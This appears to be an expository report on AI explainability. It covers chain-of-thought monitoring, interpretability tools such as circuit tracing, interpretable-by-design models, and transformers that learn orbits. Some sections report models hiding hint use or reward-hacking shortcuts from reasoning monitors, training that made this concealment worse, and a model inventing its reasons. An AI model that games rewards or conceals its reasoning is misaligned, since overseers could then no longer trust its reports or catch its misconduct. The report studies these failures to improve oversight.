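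The looser standard suits METR's purpose, which is to catch models doing something they shouldn't. METR gave a second model the problem and the first model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. It flagged about 99% even when the clue was trivial, perhaps because a right answer without the necessary mathematics looks suspicious.

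Even with those figures, most of the detector's alarms would be false if the behaviour were rare enough, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts were false. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms would be correct. METR also needed what it called a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues at all, and that prompt could have made the models more open about using them. It therefore tried prompts meant to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest efforts of this kind.

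Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, several of them much newer. A simple hint gave the wrong answer outright. A complex one might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by four. X is 23 and D is 3, and 26 mod 4 is 2, so the hint points to option C.

With simple hints, GPT-5.5 silently gave the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer without a hint. With complex hints, this difference was no more than five points for any model. When models did follow a complex hint, they generally worked through it in writing. Dhoot and Hao note that this doesn't show that the models tend to be honest, since a model that can't decode a hint silently can't hide that it used the hint.

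The protection may therefore shrink as models improve. Most of the 11 models needed written reasoning to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. So far, models have often written out their reasoning even when they could have skipped it. In that part of the study, every model concealed fewer than 30% of the hints it followed, for each type of hint.

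### An influence that needs no working out

A model can use a patient's sex without having to decipher it, unlike a coded hint. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 22 facts about each patient, such as age, sex and hormone levels, and asked which of ten thyroid conditions the patient had. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so it couldn't have chosen the diagnosis first and made up reasons afterwards.

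For each patient, they ran the model many times with the sentence about the patient's sex and many times without it. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the sentence and p₀ the share without it, then the sentence influenced at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 runs with the sentence stating the patient's sex and in 405 of 1,000 without it. Then at least 95 of the 500 correct diagnoses, or 19%, depended on knowing the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues found an average of 19% for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. For a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the average was 24%. A faithful model would have given each fact as a reason at least that often, but Qwen3-8B almost never gave either as a reason in its reasoning.

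A second experiment tested when the patient's sex influenced the model's answer. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the answer had settled. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and had the model answer at once. If the model had simply combined the patient's sex with its finished reasoning, this should have had nearly the full effect, but it had about 7% of that effect. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, even though the text didn't give sex as a reason. Bürger and colleagues don't know how this happens. The patient's sex may slightly change many small choices in the reasoning, such as which disease to consider first.

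These were small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and a larger one might mention more. But the result is compatible with METR's. A model that needs several steps to decode a clue writes those steps out, but it may write nothing about a fact that only makes one conclusion a little more likely. Most of the dangerous inputs in this report are facts like that. Asthma lowered a risk score, an antibiotic order raised one, and nobody could establish how a defendant's sex affected a COMPAS score. If a language model had done the scoring, its written reasons might well have left these inputs out.

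### Rewarding reasons for how they read

One remedy, training models to write better reasons, can go wrong. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it gets the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

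A made-up scoring scheme shows how penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can encourage it to hide them. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average. A shortcut always passes and earns 1 point, but the grader deducts 0.7 if the reasoning mentions it. A shortcut therefore earns 0.3 points if the model mentions it, less than an honest attempt, and 1 point if it doesn't. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most points, so it favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

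Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 at the start:

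| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model's conduct got worse, but anyone judging it by its vocabulary would have seen a great improvement. The vocabulary also changed much more than the number of open admissions, so the model may have started describing its shortcuts in blander language.

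This was one small run that Google didn't use for any product. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading even when developers don't intend it to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly, when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. One plausible explanation is that the original model wrote like an honest problem-solver, so the penalty preserved that style while the reward changed the behaviour.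 Chua and Evans also found evidence that models' written reasoning becomes less faithful when developers train them with reward models, which score answers automatically, often by imitating human preferences.

The same problem could arise under any rule that grades explanations by reading them. The EU Court of Justice wants explanations of credit decisions to be short, clear and true to the procedure the company actually applied. A regulator can judge whether a letter is short and clear by reading it, and a company could easily train a language model to write short, clear refusal letters. To judge whether a letter is true, the regulator has to change the facts it cites, and some it doesn't, and see whether the decision changes. Only that kind of test gives a company a reason to make its letters true.

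### Reasoning that users can't read

Users often can't see the raw chain of thought. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models give them a summary instead. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that one of the company's main interfaces for developers has no official format for raw reasoning, because the models OpenAI hosts won't offer it "for the time being". Its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do provide the raw text, as do the DeepSeek and Qwen models that Young tested.

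When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning: the user's experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring that reasoning. The second is a version of the trade-secret argument. The text doesn't reveal the model's weights, but rivals could use it to train their own models. The third is stronger than the Gemini run may suggest. If customers read the raw reasoning, a company will want it to be polite and presentable, and training the model to write that way could make the reasoning less informative. A company that keeps the text private can more easily avoid such training.

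But that leaves users with less information than the company has. Young searched the models' reasoning and their final answers for words related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The search was crude, but with a gap that large, someone who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

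A summary of the chain of thought may keep some of what the answer leaves out, but it can be unfaithful to the chain of thought, which can itself be unfaithful to the computation. If the chain of thought mentioned a decisive fact 70% of the time and the summary kept 80% of those mentions, the user would see the fact 56% of the time. A user who can't see the chain of thought can't measure either rate. Users also depend on the company to provide the summary. Developers who asked for "concise" summaries from several OpenAI models began to get empty ones, according to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on the company's forum.

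Outside researchers lose access too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company didn't share their raw chains of thought. The EU's approach to credit scores suggests a compromise in which the company shows these to a court or an approved auditor but not to competitors.

Some checks still work when a model's reasoning is hidden. The calculation that exposed the influence of a patient's sex compares only the final diagnoses, with and without one sentence in the prompt. A hospital could repeat it on a model whose reasoning it has never seen, if it can afford the many runs and thinks to test for the influence of sex.

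## Reading a language model's internal computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But the researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

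A rough estimate is enough for this method. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 and still be closest to the right one.

The model's reply correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but not why the model answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Varying the prompt exposed the influence of a patient's sex on diagnoses, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the method the model described and the one it used give the same sum for every pair of numbers. Researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to tell which method it used.

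### A readable stand-in for the model

Looking inside is hard because a language model's neurons, the small units that do much of its calculating, tend to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained new units to stand in for them. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active for each token. Training pushed the units to reproduce what the neurons did while keeping as few of them active as possible. Researchers then named a unit by reading the texts that activated it. (They call these units "features", although they are steps inside the computation and not facts about a case.)

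To explain one answer, the researchers follow five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which of the new units are active.
2. Wherever the new units fail to reproduce the original, add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. Calculate how much each active unit raises or lowers each later one, and draw the results as arrows. The drawing is an attribution graph.
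4. Remove the weak units and arrows, and group similar units together.
5. Change some of the units' values in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the stand-in rather than the model itself. Rudin's objection to imitation models applies here too. The error nodes make the stand-in give the same answer as the model on this prompt, but the stand-in could reach that answer in a different way.

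In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the value of the units for "ends in 6". The path for the size of the sum hardly changed, but the last digit did, and the model answered 98, as if the last digits being added were 9 and 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, though, not 92 as adding 6 and 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 is also slightly odd, because 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92. The label "near 92" probably leaves out some of what the model computes about the sum's size.

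The graph also contains a unit for the specific combination of a 6 and a 9, and some simple algebra shows why the model needs such a step. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. If the two digits are x and y, its total is:

t(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c

It follows that:

t(1, 4) + t(2, 3) = t(1, 3) + t(2, 4)

A unit for "the sum is 5" would need a positive total for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because each digit contributes separately, these two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those would therefore be positive too, and the unit would wrongly respond to it. The model therefore needs intermediate units for particular combinations of digits, which later units can collect.

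The unit for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic prompts, such as when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that unit with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the label than the arithmetic prompt alone, because nobody had chosen the unit with journals in mind.

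Another of their examples resembles the two storm programs. Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph showed both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with California units taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They could therefore find an intermediate step and change it, much as the barometer's owner could replace the storm rate for low pressure.

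The method can also detect when a model makes up its reasons. In a case similar to the hint tests, Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

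Part of the shortfall comes from the stand-in, whose new units had a reconstruction error of 21.7% on a normalised scale for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the stand-in predicts the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grow from layer to layer. The graph therefore shows that other steps strongly affect the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model sometimes does something like carrying.

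The graphs also take as given the model's attention, which is how it weights earlier words, even though attention is sometimes what needs explaining. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph connected option B to the answer "B" but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its interpretability papers, lists an update on the team's study of attention from later in 2025.

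Responses to unusual inputs are harder to trace. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node. The stand-in works only on a certain range of prompts, and an auditor may be most interested in prompts outside that range.

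People can also misread the units. From sample texts alone, the team first thought the unit for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, few enough to plot the unit's response to every one. The same check isn't possible for patients, because nobody can list every possible patient.

Lindsey and colleagues say that if a safety check using their method found nothing wrong with a model, that should reduce suspicion only modestly, because there would be a good chance that they had missed the problem.

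### A test with planted rules

Interesting examples don't show whether such methods help anyone predict a model's decisions. Outsiders can now test this, partly because Anthropic released its tools for use on other companies' open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the most careful comparison so far, included circuit tracing.

The researchers controlled how truthful the models' explanations were because they worried that a tool might look useful when asking the model would have worked as well. They took Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, and trained 720 versions of it to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each version followed its own randomly chosen decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten facts in each case. A third of the models learned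 to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts, and the rest learned only to make the decisions.

An agent made of two larger language models then saw ten random cases with a model's decisions, wrote down the rule it inferred, and used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Some versions of the agent also got the output of one tool for the same ten cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

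| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's answer to "because…" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

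Gradients here measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, and relevance patching is a related method. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal state into units that can be named. Only the agent in the second row saw explanations.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked as well as or better than every internal method. In the other two groups, gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Each average is uncertain by about plus or minus two points, but every tool was tested on the same models and ten cases, so the comparison is more reliable than those margins suggest.

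Even with truthful explanations, the agent got 18% of new cases wrong. One likely reason is that each explanation covered only the branch of the tree that applied to its case, and the experiment cut the explanation off after ten tokens. A rule that uses four facts has 16 branches, so ten cases can't cover them all.

In practice, a hospital or court wouldn't know which column of the table applied. Asking the model gained almost nine points if its explanations were true and lost about two if they were false. Relevance patching gained less than true explanations did, but it helped in every column.

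Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. For the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information about the model's decision that the tool's output adds to the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new case. If the explanation already contains everything relevant, I is zero and the tool can't help, however much it reveals about the model.

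### Why gradients helped and other tools didn't

The researchers suggest that most of the tools detected which facts the model was reading, while gradients detected which facts it was using. In the car-buying models, they used each tool to score the importance of each fact, then examined why the scores varied. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation came from whether the fact was part of the planted rule. For the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into words, 47% came from which fact it was, such as colour or brand, and only 2% from whether the rule used it. The sparse autoencoder's scores were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from the rest. The analysis of variation didn't cover circuit tracing, which may have failed for another reason.

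Gradients improved accuracy only slightly, but they helped more with finding the relevant facts. The researchers scored the agents' rules on whether they named the right facts, with 100 for a perfect list. For the models without explanations, the average was 62 with no tool and 78 with relevance patching. Much of the remaining difficulty was in finding the cut-offs, such as how risky a request had to be. When the rules used four facts, the agent's accuracy was about 57% to 61% with every tool, barely better than always guessing the more common answer.

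An AI coding agent spent about 25 hours looking for better ways to use the same tools. It tried 78 variants and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

The experiment favours the tools in some ways, because the rules were short and every relevant fact had a label in the prompt. As Zhong and colleagues conclude, a tool that fails under these conditions will probably do no better on a real model with a hidden bias.

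I am more cautious about applying it to circuit tracing. The sparse autoencoders and the circuit tracer relied on ready-made units for Gemma 2, which may not have included any for a rule the researchers trained in later. The agent also read each tool's output without doing any experiments, whereas Lindsey and colleagues spent an hour or two on a typical graph and then checked it by intervening. Pando shows that current circuit tracing doesn't help much as an automatic report, but it is weaker evidence of what an expert could learn from circuit tracing.

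The agent with no tool was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't choose its ten cases. An auditor who can run a model freely can change one fact at a time and see which changes reverse the decision. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of questioning the next step for the benchmark. They also tested a simple program that was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among trees that fitted those decisions, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. So knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as gradients, which require access to the model's weights.

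### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interventions can show that an account of a model is wrong, but several incompatible accounts may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One network had learned a function called XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

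| Inputs | At least one | Both | First only | Second only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could check for "at least one" and rule out "both", or it could check for "first only" and "second only" and accept either.

The researchers first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two candidate methods of computing XOR and looked for parts of the network that behaved like each method's steps. They tested each match by changing those parts and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network used that method. Both methods passed perfectly,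 and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Researchers studying a language model's internal computation have a single model and can see every weight in it, whereas a Rashomon set contains many models that fit the same data. Reading the code was enough to tell the two storm programs apart because their programmers had written the steps separately. A trained network isn't divided into steps, so researchers have to decide where each one begins and ends.

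These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so an account of how a network computes it doesn't have to pass many tests. A more demanding task might rule out more accounts. Results from networks that learned several functions at once partly support this, since they had fewer valid accounts for each function, at least up to four functions. But larger networks had more, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

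They don't think the simplest account should automatically be preferred, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They consider it reasonable to stop looking for a single true account and require only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. This standard works well for the addition example, because reversing "ends in 6" produces 98 whichever account of Haiku is best.

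It works less well for someone in the EU who has been refused a loan and has a right to know the procedure "actually applied". If thousands of different explanations of a credit model were valid, a company could choose the one that sounded best, and a court's expert might find nothing false in it.

### Training a model to be readable

Another approach is to decide in advance what the steps will be. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Before training, they used other language models to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". They then trained Steerling to recognise these concepts and use them to choose its words.

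Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer. At the end, where a transformer would convert its internal state directly into a score for each possible word, Steerling first splits that state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that it discovered in training, and a remainder. The score for the word y is:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + r · W

Here kᵢ is how active named concept i is, from 0 to 1. Kᵢ and W are the lists of numbers that represent that concept and the word y, so Kᵢ · W measures how strongly the concept promotes the word. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, which are about three times as numerous, and r is the remainder.

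This gives an exact account of the last step. If the concept "state elections" adds two points to a word's score, switching it off at this stage removes exactly two points. Post-hoc methods can't guarantee that. The pneumonia model was similar in that a doctor could see the points for asthma and delete them.

But the sum is exact partly by definition. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the sum would equal the score even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the score passes through the concepts, which is 87.6% for Steerling. That figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 6 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones 1 and the remainder 1, the measure is 7/8, or 87.5%. It is also 87.5% if the named concepts contribute 1 point and the unnamed ones 6, although a reader could then understand very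 little of the score.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the concepts became active. The part of the model that splits up the internal state has only about 4% of the parameters, and the transformer that feeds it is as hard to read as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The pneumonia model's curves started from the patient's records, whereas Steerling's sum starts from concepts that the transformer has already activated.

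A concept can also include information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The numbers would still correctly predict what happens if someone switches the concept off, but anyone reading the label wouldn't know that gender was involved. The overlapping disease features in the pneumonia data caused a similar problem. Steerling's training penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but the measured overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

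Steerling's design helps with a problem that SHAP faces, which is how to run a model with some of its inputs missing. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, so a blank is a natural way to represent a missing word. It uses Integrated Gradients to assign credit to the words in a prompt, and this method is still subject to the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for such credits.

### What readability costs

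Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. It's hard to tell from this how much the readable design reduced performance, because a conventional model that used as little computation as Steerling would also have done worse than those models.

Madsen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training smaller models with and without the concepts, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Their measures of readability also improved with model size. This is encouraging, but the estimates of how low each model's error could eventually fall are very uncertain, so I wouldn't extend the result to the largest models yet. A fixed list of 33,000 concepts also makes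 up a smaller share of a larger model, and a more capable model might need a longer list.

In the main training run, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell by about a quarter from their peak, and a late version of the model couldn't be steered reliably by its concepts. The researchers blame the fall in MMLU on how they hid words during training, which has more to do with learning to fill in blanks than with the concepts.

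The clearest sign of a drawback is that the researchers kept the remainder. Removing it would have forced every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts and raised the 87.6% to 100%, but when they tried this in a smaller model, its abilities suffered too much.

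## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Researchers who look inside a language model rarely know what they ought to find there. Planetary motion is an easier test because the right answer is known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

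F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the law also covers tides and falling apples. A researcher can therefore train a model on orbits and check whether it has learned Newton's law or only Kepler's ellipses.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position from the earlier ones. The training data were ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. On new systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

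### A test with a few known forces

Someone who knows Newton's law and can see an orbit needs only one measurement of the force to work out the rest. If the force is 1 at a distance of 1, it must be 0.25 at a distance of 2. Vafa and colleagues gave the model more help by training it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. A much simpler method, which estimated each force from the most similar known cases, did well with the same examples when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

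A broader test gave the same result. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different random combination of the quantities in Newton's theory, and trained a copy of the model on each. If the model had organised orbits by those quantities, it would have made similar predictions for two planets in nearly the same state. Instead, it often made different predictions for such planets and similar predictions for planets in very different states.

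Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly in a small version of the force test. Any of them could have stated Newton's law, but the researchers hadn't told them that the numbers were forces.

### Searching for a short formula

To find out what rule the model's wrong answers followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Ordinary regression only finds the best weights for a formula chosen in advance. In the most common version of symbolic regression, a computer combines variables, constants and operations such as addition, keeps the formulas that fit best, alters them and repeats. It can't try every formula, since even ten symbols allow ten billion strings of length ten. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes two alternatives, one that finds weights for a fixed list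 of terms and one that looks for properties, such as symmetry, that help split the problem into smaller ones.

A good fit isn't enough. Suppose someone measures forces of 16, 4 and 1 at distances of 1, 2 and 4.

| Formula | Symbols | Average squared error | Force at distance 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 42 | 7 |
| 16 / r | 3 | 8.3 | 2 |
| 16 / (r × r) | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 × r × r − 22.5 × r + 35 | 11 | 0 | 79 |

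The last two formulas fit the measurements perfectly but give very different predictions at a distance of 8. Symbolic regression therefore scores formulas higher for smaller errors and lower for extra length, which favours the third. This assumes that the true law is simple, which the three measurements can't prove.

Vafa and colleagues trained their model on the sizes of forces in thousands of systems, then ran the search on five samples of its predictions.

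| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. When the researchers ran the search on the simpler method's predictions, it found the true law all five times, so the search did not cause the errors.

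They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That goes a little beyond the evidence. All five samples came from one model's predictions for the same kind of system. If no short formula describes those predictions, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample, and the formulas will differ even if the model processes every system the same way.

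The simpler method also had an unfair advantage, because it knew the masses. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass:

a = F / m_planet = G × m_star / r²

The planet's mass cancels out, so nobody could infer it from the orbit around a much heavier star. But this can't explain all of the failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the strongest was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned m₁ / eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

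Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why the model could predict orbits accurately without the law of gravity. They trained models on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training had rewarded the models only for predicting the next move, and a partly wrong board was good enough for that.

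### A network built around forces

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did recover Newton's law from a neural network. They trained it on 30 years of real motion records for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons). One part of the network calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies. The network applies it to the two bodies in opposite directions, adds up the interactions on each body, and divides the total by a number specific to that body to predict its acceleration. Training adjusted both the interaction and the bodies' numbers.

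Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the learned interaction alone. Newton's formula scored best out of more than 100 million. The number learned for each body was roughly its mass, with an average error of 9%. When they replaced the neural interaction with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. A planet's own orbit doesn't reveal its mass, so the estimates were worst for bodies that hardly pull on any others, such as Venus, which has no moon.

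The network's structure already included Newton's second law, because it divided the force on a body by that body's number, and his third, because it made the interactions equal and opposite. Lemos and colleagues say that the method worked only because of such assumptions. The network learned the inverse square, the role of the masses and the masses themselves from the data, but the idea that forces between pairs of bodies explain motion was built in.

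The network learned from accelerations, which are much closer to forces than positions are, and the researchers knew which part of it to search. It's hard to say which of these differences from the transformer mattered most.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for training choices that would lead an ordinary transformer to represent gravitational force. They began with the coordinates, each of which Vafa and colleagues had divided into 7,000 bins. Every bin was treated as a separate word, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this badly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit was four fuzzy clouds, which made distance hard to calculate.

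Using plain numbers instead of bins solved that problem, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from imperfect ones. It then predicted better than the version with bins, but it still represented the ellipse most precisely.

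The decisive choice was how many past positions the model received. For a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. For example, suppose a planet circles at a distance of 1, where the star's pull is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. In one step, the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. The pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

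A model that gets only two of a planet's positions needs something equivalent to the gravitational pull to predict the third, but a model that gets 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of each model's internal values could reproduce the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
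|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two models by their test scores would pick Kepler's approach over Newton's. The choice would matter if a comet knocked the planet onto a new path. The ellipse through its old positions would then be useless, while the force calculation would need only two positions from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on forces will do better in unfamiliar situations.

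Two positions were enough partly because every star in these simulations pulled equally hard. In the earlier simulations the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and two positions don't show how strong the pull is. The researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's law has this form.

A high R² also doesn't prove that the model uses the force. Proving that would require changing the model's internal values, as researchers did when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California. Liu and colleagues point out that their method works only for quantities that people already know to look for.

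### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Even a complete account of how the model works wouldn't show that planets work the same way. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better models and better explanations don't show this by themselves. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model, so neither tests whether the model works the way the world does.

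Their first example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Attribution maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The markers helped because the positive and negative images came from different sources. In this case testing exposed the mistake, because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps alone couldn't have shown which features were signs of disease.

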